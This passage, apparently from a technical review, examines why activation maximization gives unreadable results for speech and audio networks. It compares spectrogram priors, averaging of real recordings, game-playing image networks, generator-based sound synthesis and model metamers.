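In another part of the 2018 study, Krug and Stober used two techniques to mark which parts of real speech recordings mattered most to the network's prediction. Neither technique revealed anything they recognised as typical of a letter. In one recording of an "a", the important region was the start of the utterance, at all frequencies, rather than the frequency bands that characterise a vowel. So some of the difficulty remains even when the input is real speech. This doesn't prove that the viewer is the problem, however, because the network may have relied on the sounds around the vowel, as Krug and Stober suggest.

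Separating the two explanations would require an experiment on images with a similar network, the same penalties and the same number of steps. Krug and Stober didn't run one, and based their comparison on the general experience that image results are easier to read. Much of that experience comes from studies with stronger regularizers.

### How weak the penalties were

Krug and Stober describe their method as "weakly regularized". The L1 and L2 penalties depend on the size of the values but not on their arrangement, so shuffling all 26,368 values of a spectrogram would change neither penalty. As the previous section showed, the total variation penalty is lower for the row of pixels 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 than for 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. The L1 and L2 penalties are the same for both rows, because the values add up to 2 in each and their squares to 1.36.

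The objective therefore did not favour the continuous bands and sudden onsets of speech over speckle. Without such a preference, activation maximization tends to produce noise from image networks too, so it might well have failed on a photograph classifier under the same conditions. The 2018 result is thus weaker evidence about sound in particular than it first appears.

In 2020 Krug and Stober changed the L1 penalty weight to 15 and the L2 weight to 0.1, each divided by the size of the input region that affects a neuron. If they measured that region in time steps, a neuron affected by all 206 steps gets an L1 weight of about 0.073, more than 70 times the earlier value, and an L2 weight of about half the earlier value. The optimal inputs for deeper layers still looked unnatural. This suggests that a heavier L1 penalty is not enough to make them look natural, but Krug and Stober also optimized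 for five neurons at once and took only 16 steps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalty strength.

Krug's doctoral thesis, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), reports the same difference between layers for a speech recogniser. Patterns in early layers resemble parts of spectrograms, while those in deeper layers are "highly unnatural".

### What the result implies about letters

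Krug and Stober conclude from the unreadable optimum that the network "did not learn a single abstract representation for the letters". They find this unsurprising because a letter's pronunciation depends on its context.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the optimal input. An abstract representation of "a" would respond to the letter however a speaker pronounces it. It would have no single typical spectrogram, so its optimal input could easily be an unreadable mixture. A network with separate representations for each pronunciation could also give an unreadable result at the output. Weak regularization could make the optimum unreadable in either case.

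Comparing the network's responses to different groups of real sounds is more informative. Krug and Stober did this in 2020, grouping recordings once by letter and once by phoneme, and measured how distinct the clusters of similar responses were. In the deeper layers, phonemes formed more distinct clusters than letters, even though the network's task was to predict letters. This fits their view that the network organises speech more by sound than by spelling. But the evidence is only moderate, because the clusters were most distinct in layer 9, where they were large and didn't match the usual categories of phonemes.

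### The argument against a stronger prior

One remedy is to add a prior that makes the optimized input resemble real speech. Krug and Stober mention a penalty based on a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic data. They didn't use one because they thought it would favour results that resemble the data over insight into what the recogniser had learned. Fel and colleagues later raised a similar objection to image generators.

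Krug gives a more specific reason in the thesis. If the objective also rewards closeness to real examples, the result can't show whether a neuron responds to unrealistic patterns too.

The argument is strongest against priors that have learned what speech sounds like. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) uses a prior of natural speech and reports that activation maximization can then generate examples of different classes. The total variation penalty and small random shifts in time are weaker priors than this, but stronger than the L1 and L2 penalties. Krug and Stober tried neither, though they cite the total variation penalty. These two priors build in much less knowledge of speech than a learned speech prior does, so the argument gives little reason to avoid them.

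### Averaging real speech instead

Krug and Stober's alternative starts from recordings. They call it normalized averaging of aligned inputs, or NAvAI, and it works as follows:

1. Run the recogniser on the training recordings and cut out the 206-step stretch behind each predicted letter. Leave out stretches that run past the end of a recording, and those for which the network predicted a blank or a repeated letter.
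2. In each stretch, find the time step that mattered most to the prediction.
3. Crop one side of the stretch so that this step is in the centre. If it is step 123, for example, remove the first 39 steps.
4. Average all the aligned stretches that the network labelled with the same letter.
5. Subtract the average over all letters from "a" to "z".

The second step uses either sensitivity analysis or layer-wise relevance propagation. Sensitivity analysis computes the gradient of the letter's score, as activation maximization does, but uses it only to locate the important moment. Krug and Stober tried both the highest and the lowest gradient. When the network is already almost certain of a letter, hardly any change can raise the score further, so the changes that would lower it may be a better guide. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network and divides it among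 the neurons in each layer according to their contribution.

The subtraction is necessary because the averages for different letters look almost the same. Features common to all speech, such as higher intensity at low frequencies, hide the differences. If stretches labelled "a" average 0.5 at some point in the spectrogram and all letters together average 0.3, the pattern for "a" is 0.2 there. The result is a map of differences from the overall average rather than a spectrogram.

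Without alignment, the maps showed only a change between high and low values in the middle, with no letter-specific pattern. After alignment, the map for "a" had two bands, at around 700 and 2,700 Hz. Krug and Stober identify these as formants, the strong frequency bands that characterise a vowel. The map for "t" showed a brief rise in intensity across all frequencies, especially high ones. This matches the short burst of sound when a speaker releases the air behind a "t".

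The burst appeared only when the stretches were aligned by sensitivity. With relevance propagation, the formants of "a" were still visible but the burst was not. If the alignment is off by a few steps, averaging blurs the result in time, which hides a short burst but not a longer vowel.

In the thesis, Krug tested a later version of the alignment on TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings with the time of every phoneme marked. For a small phoneme recogniser, the predicted phoneme was at the centre of 3.7% of the stretches before alignment and 59.3% after it. For a deeper network, the figure rose from 3.6% to only 38.8%. Krug suspects that the deeper network had memorised individual examples and did not always rely on the phoneme. If so, alignment works best on networks that have learned general features.

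### What the averages leave out

Krug and Stober judged the maps by eye, and they acknowledge that reading them takes some knowledge of spectrograms. Their check on "a" was also loose. They say its two bands make sense because vowels combine different formants, but many other pairs of bands would fit that explanation. In 2020 they found bands near 700 and 1,900 Hz for the vowel in "cat". The 2018 map for "a" looked most like this vowel, so they concluded that the letter was mostly pronounced this way in the recordings. They don't discuss why the upper band was at 2,700 Hz in the 2018 map.

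The average for "a" shares a weakness with the optimal input, since both use one picture to represent several sounds. Krug explains in the thesis that the most common pronunciation can dominate the average. The 2018 paper leaves separate maps for different pronunciations to future work.

Krug and Stober also warn that the method doesn't identify which features the network uses. Two formants appear in the map for "a", but the network may rely on only one of them. The recogniser affects the map only by labelling the stretches and choosing where to centre them, so two recognisers that agreed on both would produce the same map, even if one relied on the lower formant and the other on the upper. In an optimized input, by contrast, patterns appear because they raise the activation. The 2020 version of the averaging method partly addresses this problem by fading out the parts of the average that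 have little effect on the prediction.

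## Why spectrograms are harder to optimize and to read than photographs

An optimized spectrogram may look meaningless because it is unlike any real sound, or because the person looking at it can't read spectrograms. Krug and Stober suggested both explanations in 2018 but had no experiment to distinguish them. Better optimization could fix the first problem but not the second.

### The two axes mean different things

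Both axes of a photograph measure position, but a spectrogram has one axis for time and one for frequency. In *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the two axes alike. Moving a sound along the time axis changes only when it occurs, but moving it far enough along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging an object in a photograph only makes it look closer, whereas enlarging a pattern in a spectrogram makes the sound longer and stretches its frequencies.

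This matters for random shifts, which suit photographs because a dog moved by four pixels is still a dog. For comparison, take the two bands at 700 and 2,700 Hz that Krug and Stober found for the letter "a", and move them up by four frequency bins. The usual formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700).

This example assumes that the spectrogram's 128 bins cover 0 to 8,000 Hz and are evenly spaced in mels. Since 8,000 Hz is about 2,840 mels, each bin is about 22.2 mels wide and four bins are about 88.8. The formula f = 700(10^(m/2595) − 1) converts mels (m) back to hertz (f).

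| Original frequency | In mels | Four bins higher | Back in hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 Hz | 781.2 | 869.9 | about 815 Hz |
| 2,700 Hz | 1,781.2 | 1,869.9 | about 2,980 Hz |

The lower band rises by 16% and the upper one by 10%. A listener might hear a different vowel or a different speaker, since formants depend on both. A shift of four steps along the time axis, at 8 milliseconds per step, would only delay the sound by 32 milliseconds.

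Random shifts in frequency would also distort the optimal input. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its only non-zero weight is on the bin at 700 Hz. Averaging its activation over every shift from four bins down to four bins up spreads that weight evenly over nine bins. The optimal input becomes a band from about 594 to 815 Hz, although the neuron responds to only one of those bins. Shifting the input only in time would avoid this.

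In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) provide direct evidence that position on the frequency axis matters to a trained network. They used AlexNet, originally an image classifier, to tell male from female speakers in spectrograms of spoken digits, and it was right 95.9% of the time. They then rescaled the frequency axis by 1.5 or 0.66 so that each speaker's pitch roughly matched that of the opposite gender. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network usually named the opposite gender.

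That is a much larger change than four bins, and pitch matters more for recognising gender than for most other tasks. Becker and colleagues also tested only the network, not listeners. Still, the experiment shows that a change of scale harmless in a photograph can reverse a sound classifier's answer, so copying the image repairs unchanged could make matters worse. The experiment doesn't explain the 2018 speech result, because Krug and Stober used no random shifts.

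### One sound lies in several places, and several sounds in one

The parts of a single sound can be far apart in a spectrogram, unlike the parts of a dog in a photograph. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz also contains harmonics, frequencies at whole multiples of the pitch, such as 400 Hz and 600 Hz. On the 128 bins above, the pitch falls in the 13th bin and the tenth harmonic, at 2,000 Hz, falls in the 69th, so a reader has to connect stripes 56 bins apart to see them as one voice.

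The harmonics also have to keep the same frequency ratios. If a speaker raises their pitch by 10%, harmonics at 200, 400 and 600 Hz move to 220, 440 and 660 Hz. Moving the original harmonics up by four mel bins puts them at about 274, 490 and 707 Hz. They are still about 216 Hz apart, but 274 is not a multiple of 216, so they no longer form the harmonics of a single pitch. A logarithmic frequency axis would still leave the harmonics far apart, but Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, notes that it might help because a rise in pitch then moves every harmonic by the same distance.

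The total variation penalty would also discourage harmonics, because they are narrow stripes separated by quieter gaps, so intensity rises and falls repeatedly along the frequency axis. Weighting differences along the frequency axis less than differences along the time axis should suit voiced speech better.

Experiments suggest that ordinary convolutional networks suit photographs better than sound. An untrained convolutional network fitted to a single noisy photograph tends to reproduce the picture before the noise, so the architecture itself acts as a prior for images. In *Deep Audio Priors Emerge From Harmonic Convolutional Networks*, Freeman, Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect in sound and found little sign of it. When they fitted networks to a noisy mixture of steady tones at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz, the networks picked up the noise as quickly as the tones. They proposed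 a new type of convolution that explicitly uses harmonics.

Harmonic convolutions may not be the only solution. *On the Design of Deep Priors for Unsupervised Audio Restoration* (2021) presents a different design that removes noise, fills gaps and separates sources better than widely used audio priors, and needs less computation than harmonic convolutions. Both studies support the idea that sound needs its own priors, but because they concern the restoration of recordings, they don't show how those priors would affect activation maximization.

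Objects in a photograph usually hide one another, so almost every pixel belongs to one object. Wyse calls sounds "transparent" because several can have energy at the same frequency at the same time. Their waves add together, so two waves of the same frequency, each with a strength of 1, produce a strength of 2 when their peaks coincide, 0 when the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, and about 1.41 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. You therefore can't tell from a single value in a spectrogram how many sounds produced it or how strong each one was.

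Because sounds can overlap, a prior that favours realistic sound wouldn't necessarily stop the optimization from blending several patterns. For example, two pronunciations of "a" at once could be a realistic recording of two people talking.

Wyse saw the combined effect of these differences when he applied style transfer, which merges the content of one input with the texture of another, to spectrograms. He used VGG-19, a network trained on photographs. It combined the spectrograms' visual features in interesting ways, but the resulting sounds were much less convincing than the images that style transfer produces. Wyse thinks the structure of spectrograms is probably the reason.

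Wyse then trained a smaller network on 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 kinds of sound. This network treated frequencies as separate channels, like the red, green and blue of a photograph, so its filters moved only through time. Merging speech with a crowing rooster produced a well-integrated result, without the audible artefacts of the image network. But Wyse had changed both the training data and the architecture, so it's unclear which change mattered.

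Wav2Letter, the design that Krug and Stober used, also moves its filters only through time, so filters that slide along the frequency axis can't explain the 2018 result.

### Some spectrograms match no sound

Any grid of pixel values is a valid image, even if it shows only speckle. Spectrogram values are more constrained because software computes them from short, overlapping stretches of sound called frames. McLoughlin and colleagues give the example of 30-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart. Three consecutive frames might cover 0 to 30, 10 to 40 and 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the first and third are silent, the second must be silent too, because the other two cover all of it. An optimizer that changes spectrogram values directly doesn't enforce this constraint and can put a bright column between two silent ones.

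The rule is one case of a more general constraint, which is that a spectrogram contains more values than can be set independently. At 16,000 samples per second, each 10-millisecond step adds 160 new samples of sound, but each 30-millisecond frame yields 241 frequency strengths. Almost all possible grids of numbers therefore match no recording.

This count is inconclusive for the 2018 recogniser. If its recordings also had 16,000 samples per second, each 8-millisecond step added 128 new samples to the waveform and 128 values to the spectrogram, so the numbers are equal. The rule about silent neighbours still applies if each frame lasts at least two steps. Krug and Stober didn't report how close their optimal inputs were to the spectrogram of any real waveform.

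An impossible spectrogram can still be readable. One that breaks the rules only slightly can look like speech, while the spectrogram of a pure noise recording follows all the rules but is unreadable. Impossible spectrograms are a problem because the network never receives them in use, so a strong response to one may be poor evidence of how the network responds to real sound.

An optimized spectrogram is also hard to play as sound. A spectrogram normally records how strong each frequency is but leaves out its phase, the point that each wave has reached in its cycle. (This is the phase of the sound itself, not of the striped patterns that MACO adjusts in images.) Software has to estimate the missing phases to produce a sound. The most common method, which Griffin and Lim published in 1984, repeatedly converts between spectrogram and waveform, and Wyse notes that it sometimes gets stuck on a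 poor solution. When no waveform matches the spectrogram exactly, even a perfect method can only return a waveform that comes close. The sound a person hears then differs from the optimized input and may activate the neuron less.

### What the viewer brings

People have seen dogs from many angles, in different light, and in drawings and cartoons, so they can recognise one in a badly distorted picture. They have just as much experience of speech, but from hearing it, and most have never learned to read a spectrogram.

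Some people can read spectrograms. McLoughlin and colleagues credit Victor Zue and Ron Cole with demonstrating that spectrograms could be used for speech recognition. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021), a later paper from Krug and Stober's line of work, also says that experts can interpret audio from spectrograms. But none of the research on optimized speech inputs compares experts with beginners, so nobody has measured how much of the difficulty of reading these inputs comes from lack of training.

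Viewers' lack of training in reading spectrograms is unlikely to be the whole problem. According to the 2021 paper, optimized speech inputs often don't sound like natural speech either. Listening requires no such training, so if that were the only obstacle, playing the result should remove it. However, the paper's claim about how these inputs sound is a general observation, and some of the unnaturalness could come from the estimated phases.

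Other explanation methods meet similar difficulties even though they start from real recordings. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) says that explanations drawn on spectrograms mean less to ordinary users than those drawn on images. In its example, a home system reports an alarm, and the user would learn much more from hearing the alarm than from seeing part of a spectrogram highlighted. This claim is a reasonable motivation for the work, but it is not one of the paper's findings.

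Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, came closer to isolating what the viewer needs. They added short bursts of noise to speech and trained a network to detect them. A standard method for marking the influential parts of an input clearly picked out a burst. They then trained the same kind of network to distinguish human from synthetic speech, which it did with almost 100% accuracy, but the marked regions were hard to interpret.

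Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations. A viewer knows where a burst of noise should appear, but doesn't know in advance what marks a voice as synthetic. Both cases used the same format and method, so spectrograms can't always be unreadable. But expectations may not explain the whole difference, because the clues to a synthetic voice may also be fainter and more scattered than a burst of noise.

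How plausible an explanation looks is a weak test of it even for photographs, as the covered-square experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues showed, but it at least lets viewers reject obvious failures. Viewers who can't read spectrograms can't do even this, because they can't tell a failure from an accurate picture of an unfamiliar sound.

Tests that don't depend on the viewer are a better guide, although they can go wrong too. Gupta and colleagues removed the marked parts of the input and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Even the correct marking of the noise burst typically scored badly, because enough noise remained for the network to detect. Removing whole phonemes gave higher scores. For one speech synthesiser and one marking method, the average drop rose from about 0.001 to 0.35. Removing randomly chosen phonemes already gave 0.27, so most of this gain came from removing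 larger pieces, not from choosing the right phonemes.

The gender experiment is a good model for testing an explanation. Becker and colleagues marked the influential parts of the spectrograms, saw that they lay mostly at low frequencies, and guessed that the network was using pitch and its harmonics. When they changed both, the network's answers changed as predicted. Their digit classifier was just as accurate, at 95.8%, but they found it difficult to link the marked regions to phonemes, so they had no comparable guess to test. Being able to read the data still matters because someone has to form a hypothesis before testing it.

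### Does it help that the input is an image?

If activation maximization works well on photographs simply because people can read pictures, it should also work for networks that play video games. These networks take ordinary images as input, and anyone who knows the game can recognise the objects in them.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied activation maximization to a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and fails only about one level in 200. The method produced readable patterns for the first layer but "featureless clouds of color" for later layers.

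They tried many of the fixes known from image research. They made the random shifts larger and smaller, penalized extreme colours, and chose different objectives. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, added noise to its inputs, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

Yet the network had learned features that people can recognise. When Hilton and colleagues looked at real game frames instead, they found features in the third convolutional layer that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of platforms. The optimized images didn't show these features. A lack of skill in the viewers can't explain this, because they recognised the same objects in real frames.

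*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) reports that the usual methods fail on networks that play Atari games, as they do on those that play CoinRun. Even with all the typical regularizers, the optimized images looked nothing like valid game screens.

The researchers got readable screens by training a generator on 10,000 frames from each game. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the generated screens often showed the oxygen running low, whichever action they maximized. The only sensible action then is to surface, so they suspected that the network hadn't learned the importance of oxygen. When they watched it play, it mostly died of suffocation, which confirmed their suspicion.

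A generator can also produce readable pictures that leave out details the network needs. Rupprecht and colleagues checked this by letting networks play from the generator's reconstructions instead of the real screens. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert.

Together, the two studies are strong evidence that an image format is not enough to make activation maximization work. They are weaker evidence about what photographs have that game screens lack, which Hilton and colleagues suspect is variety. CoinRun contains only a handful of visual patterns, so the network can identify an object from a small arrangement of pixels. Such shortcuts work on game screens but give unpredictable results on the other images that optimization passes through.

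They tested a broader version of this idea, that networks learn interpretable features when their training data are varied enough. They trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. On average, the share was about 20% with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The networks' success rate on unseen levels also rose, from about 63% to 99%.

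The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also judged the features from real game frames and from how the features affected the network's predictions, not from optimized images. Variety in level layout made features easier to interpret, but the optimized images stayed unreadable. Adding random graphics for visual variety didn't help either, perhaps because the game still required little visual skill.

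The game networks differ from networks trained on photographs in two other ways, either of which might contribute to the failure. They learned from rewards instead of labelled examples, and the CoinRun network was small, with at most 32 channels in each convolutional layer. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same kind of task, once with more varied pictures and once with less varied ones, then optimize inputs for both networks.

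Lack of variety in the training data is also a less convincing explanation for the unclear results in speech. Krug and Stober trained their recogniser on recordings in which the same letter occurs in many words and voices. If only variety mattered, its deeper neurons should have given clearer results than the CoinRun network's did. They didn't, although the weak penalties used in 2018 could also explain that.

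## Attempts to produce optimized sounds that people can interpret

### Optimizing the sound wave itself

Some speech networks take the sound wave as input instead of a spectrogram. An optimizer that changes the wave directly always returns a sound, because a loudspeaker can play any list of sample values. This also avoids the need to estimate missing phases.

*Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) applies activation maximization to Wav2Vec2, a network that Facebook trained on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech. Convolutional layers convert the wave, which has 16,000 samples per second, into one list of 768 numbers every 20 milliseconds. A 12-layer transformer then updates each list using the others. The experiment maximizes the values at single positions in these lists.

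The loop uses the weighted Fourier method from image research. It weights each frequency f by 1/f, which discourages hiss. Before measuring the activation, it shifts the wave slightly in time and adds a little noise.

In one version, the objective rewards the neuron at a single moment, penalizes its neighbours and encourages silence the rest of the time. This discourages the repetition that Krug and Stober saw in their optimal inputs. For early transformer layers, the author describes the results as "faintly speech-like" and suggests they might represent phonemes or parts of phonemes. Another version, which rewards the neuron at every moment, produced chaotic sounds with some repeating features. The author also posted samples from later layers but didn't describe how they sound.

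This is an informal report without a listener study. The author knew that the network had learned speech, and didn't compare the results with the filtered noise the loop started from or with results from an untrained network. The 1/f weighting makes low frequencies stronger than high ones, as they generally are in speech, so some of the faint resemblance may come from that weighting.

### Searching through a speech decoder

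*Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* uses a much stronger prior and reports ratings from listeners. The network under study recognises 35 spoken commands, such as "left" and "off", from spectrograms with 82.75% accuracy. The prior comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The researchers trained one on the same collection of commands and kept the decoder, the half that turns codes into spectrograms. They then used activation maximization to change only the code. To hear the results, they used WaveNet, a network that generates speech from spectrograms.

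They compared this method with optimizing the spectrogram directly, using 10,000 random starts for each command. The classifier recognised the intended command in 96.8% of the direct results and 92.1% of those made with the decoder. A second classifier with the same design, trained separately, recognised only 7.6% of the direct results but 67.5% of the decoder's, where guessing would give about 3%. Most of the direct results had therefore depended on peculiarities of the first classifier. Even with the decoder, the second classifier often mistook sounds meant to be "up", "tree" or "go" for other commands.

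The researchers recruited listeners through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Five people rated each recording from 1 ("bad", meaning completely unclear speech) to 5 ("excellent"), for a total of 3,150 ratings.

| Start of the optimization | Spectrogram optimized directly | Code optimized through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 of 35 commands averaged above 1.5 | 23 of 35 commands averaged above 1.5 |
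| Real recording | Average rating 3.58 | Average rating 2.97 |

WaveNet alone limited the ratings to about 4. The decoder lowered them further for real recordings because it blurs whatever passes through it. It clearly helped from random starts, but 12 commands still scored below 1.5, which is halfway between "bad" and "poor".

The task may also have made the sounds seem clearer than they were. Participants saw the intended command before rating, and someone who expects "left" may hear it in an unclear sound. The researchers had also selected only results that reached the target command. The ratings are evidence that a decoder can bring noise closer to speech, but not that a listener could tell from the sound which command a neuron detects. Testing that would require listeners to choose among the 35 commands without seeing the label.

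### Maximizing and minimizing from the same start

Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, used a generator to study a network that detects singing. The network takes a spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of music, and its single output neuron gives the probability that someone is singing. The researchers trained the generator on pop music to turn a code z of 128 random numbers into a spectrogram G(z). They then looked for the code that maximizes

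a(G(z)) + λ log p(z).

Here a is the neuron's activation before it is converted into a probability, and p(z) is the probability density of the code under the normal distribution used to train the generator. Apart from a constant, log p(z) equals −½Σzᵢ². The second term therefore penalizes codes with unusually large values, for which the generator may not produce realistic music.

Even a generator doesn't guarantee a realistic result. Mishra and colleagues tried 27 combinations of λ, step size and number of steps. The worst produced activations as high as 78 and spectrograms whose strongest values were about ten times those in real music.

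To choose a combination without inspecting every picture, they compared the activations of 50 generated spectrograms with those of the 50 real excerpts that excited the neuron most:

D = (μᵣ − μ₉)² + σᵣ + σ₉ − 2√(σᵣσ₉).

μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and variance of the activations for real excerpts, and μ₉ and σ₉ are those for generated ones. If the real activations have a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 9 and a variance of 4, D is 9 + 1 + 4 − 4 = 10. The best combination scored 1.65, the median one 35.9 and the worst about 1,558. This measure penalizes activations that are too high to be natural, so it deliberately prefers inputs that fall short of the maximum. But it ignores the sound itself. Fifty bursts of noise would score a perfect 0 if their activations had the right mean and variance.

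With the best combination, Mishra and colleagues ran the optimization twice from the same code, once to maximize the activation and once to minimize it. One code started at an activation of −0.5, or a 38% probability of singing. Maximizing raised the activation to 5.83, or 99.7%, and minimizing lowered it to −6.23, or 0.2%. In four such pairs, the maximized spectrograms had stronger harmonics, little energy below the range of the voice and few drum hits. The minimized ones had more bass and sharper drum hits. The researchers say their own first listening tests agreed with what they saw, but they left a large listening test to future work. They proposed having participants predict how the network will respond to new sounds, similar to what Borowski and colleagues had people do with images.

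### When the generator can produce only speech

Suppose a generator can produce only speech and the neuron under study responds to loudness. Activation maximization will return loud speech, perhaps a shouted "ah". The generator would have returned speech for any neuron, including one with random weights, so the speech-like result is no evidence that this neuron prefers speech. A listener may still conclude that the neuron detects speech, or even that particular vowel.

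As a control, the researcher can keep the generator and change the target, either by minimizing the neuron, as Mishra and colleagues did, or by maximizing a neuron in an untrained network. Features the results share may come from the generator alone, while consistent differences between them depend on the target. In the singing study, the difference in harmonics between the two versions is informative, but their shared resemblance to pop music means little.

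This control can't separate features that the generator tends to produce together. If pop songs usually have louder drums in passages without singing, the generator may make the drums louder when the optimization removes the voice, even if drums don't affect the neuron's activation. The singing study is therefore good evidence that the neuron affects the generated audio, but weaker evidence that the neuron responds to each feature that changes.

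A second control plays sounds to the network that the generator cannot make. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) compares a neuron's highest response to a real recording with its highest response to random noise:

s = max a(recording) − max a(noise).

The noise has the same length as the recording and approximately the same mean and variance, so the two are about equally strong. A neuron that responds only to loudness should score close to zero.

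But noise differs from speech in many ways, so a high score doesn't prove that the neuron responds to speech itself. Quilted speech is a stricter comparison because it keeps the low-level properties of the sound but destroys the speech. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses it to test 340 units in a speech-selective region of an audio network. The units responded slightly but reliably less to quilted speech than to the other conditions.

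Three imaginary neurons show why both comparisons are useful. A speech-only generator could return a speech-like sound for all of them.

| What the neuron responds to | Speech | Matched noise | Quilted speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Energy in the frequency bands of vowels | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Intelligible speech | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Matched noise identifies the loudness neuron, but only quilted speech distinguishes the other two neurons. Researchers could also train one generator on speech, music and everyday noises, so that the optimization can produce any of them. The studies of spoken commands and singing didn't try this. The generator might still produce some kinds of sound more readily than others, so researchers would need to run it on other neurons for comparison.

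### Starting from a real recording

A researcher can also start the optimization from a real recording and strengthen whatever excites the neuron. Parekh and colleagues tried this in *Listen to Interpret*, where they compared their explanation method with an earlier one, FLINT. FLINT trains a second network to imitate a classifier using "attributes", which are numbers computed from the classifier's hidden layers. It uses activation maximization to show what an attribute means.

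The classifier in this comparison recognises 50 kinds of everyday sound. Parekh and colleagues took recordings of a rooster and a sheep and added white noise as strong as the original sound. They weakened each spectrogram by subtracting 10 from all its logarithmic values, then increased one attribute over 1,500 steps.

The optimization added distinct patterns to the spectrograms, but Parekh and colleagues found them very hard to interpret. Listening was "not informative either", because most of the noise remained and the patterns didn't correspond to any recognisable sound. Their explanation is that FLINT places few limits on what an attribute can encode, and that each attribute captures only a fine detail of the decision. Although people couldn't recognise the attributes as sounds, the attributes did carry relevant information, since FLINT's imitation chose the same class as the classifier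 for 73.5% of recordings.

The starting point probably contributed to the failure. Subtracting the same number everywhere on a logarithmic scale weakens the rooster and the noise equally, so the noise still covers as much of the rooster as before. Activation maximization then rewards changes that raise the attribute, but not the removal of noise that doesn't affect it. Clean recordings would have given FLINT a better chance. The evidence is also limited to a few examples, judged by the developers of a competing method. Their listening study with 15 people compared their method with another technique, SLIME, and not with FLINT.

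Starting from a clean recording would introduce a different problem. If the optimization begins with a recording of a rooster and ends with something like a rooster, the resemblance may be left over from the recording. Likewise, directly optimized recordings of spoken commands probably scored 3.58 because they still contained the original speech. The optimization contributes the difference between the starting input and the final one, so listeners should compare that difference across neurons.

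In 2021, researchers studying the speech recogniser Jasper "sonified" each feature by playing the 20 unaltered half-second clips that activated it most, and listed the words and phonemes that occurred most often in them. Early features often responded most to particular phonemes, and many responded mainly to speakers of one gender. Deeper features responded more to longer words and depended less on the speaker. The clips are easy to understand because they come from the dataset, but they don't isolate which part of a clip causes the response.

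### Sounds that match a network's internal responses

A more careful test of whether listening helps comes from work on model metamers. These are artificial inputs that produce almost the same activations in one layer of a network as a real input does. To make one, a researcher records the layer's activations f(s) for a real sound s, starts from noise x, and changes x to minimize

‖f(x) − f(s)‖².

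The later layers then match too, because they receive the same values, so the network gives both sounds the same label. Earlier layers don't have to match.

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for networks that recognise words. They optimized sound waves for 15,000 steps and used no prior for natural sound, because they wanted to compare the networks with human hearing. Sixteen listeners chose from 587 words. They recognised the words well from metamers that matched an early layer, but not from those that matched a deep one.

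One possible reason the metamers were hard to recognise was aliasing, which happens when a network discards values without smoothing them first. For example, keeping every second value of 1, −1, 1, −1 leaves 1, 1, so a rapidly alternating signal looks the same as a constant one. Feather and colleagues built a network with less aliasing and found that its metamers were easier to recognise. Those from the deepest layers were still unrecognisable, so aliasing explains only part of the problem.

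Metamers from an untrained network with reduced aliasing stayed recognisable where those from trained networks did not. A recognisable sound may therefore mean only that the layer still preserves most of the input, so it is not evidence that the network has learned anything about speech.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, repeated the experiment with two other word-recognition networks. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each from a list of 793. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers from the later layers, which sounded like noise. Failed optimization is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers kept only metamers that the network gave the same label as the real sound and whose activations matched that sound's far better than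 chance.

These listeners didn't have to read a spectrogram, and the researchers optimized the waveform directly, so no later estimate of its phases could have spoiled the sound. This is strong evidence that playing an optimized input as sound is not enough to make it interpretable. People also often failed to recognise objects in metamers from the late layers of image networks, although they easily recognise objects in photographs.

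Training the speech networks on adversarially altered sound waves made their metamers easier to recognise in four of five comparisons. Training on adversarially altered cochleagrams, a kind of spectrogram whose frequency bands are modelled on the human ear, helped more. Many late-layer metamers were still unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues also tried a total variation penalty, but only on images. It improved recognition less than adversarial training did, and the resulting metamers were still far less recognisable than real photographs.

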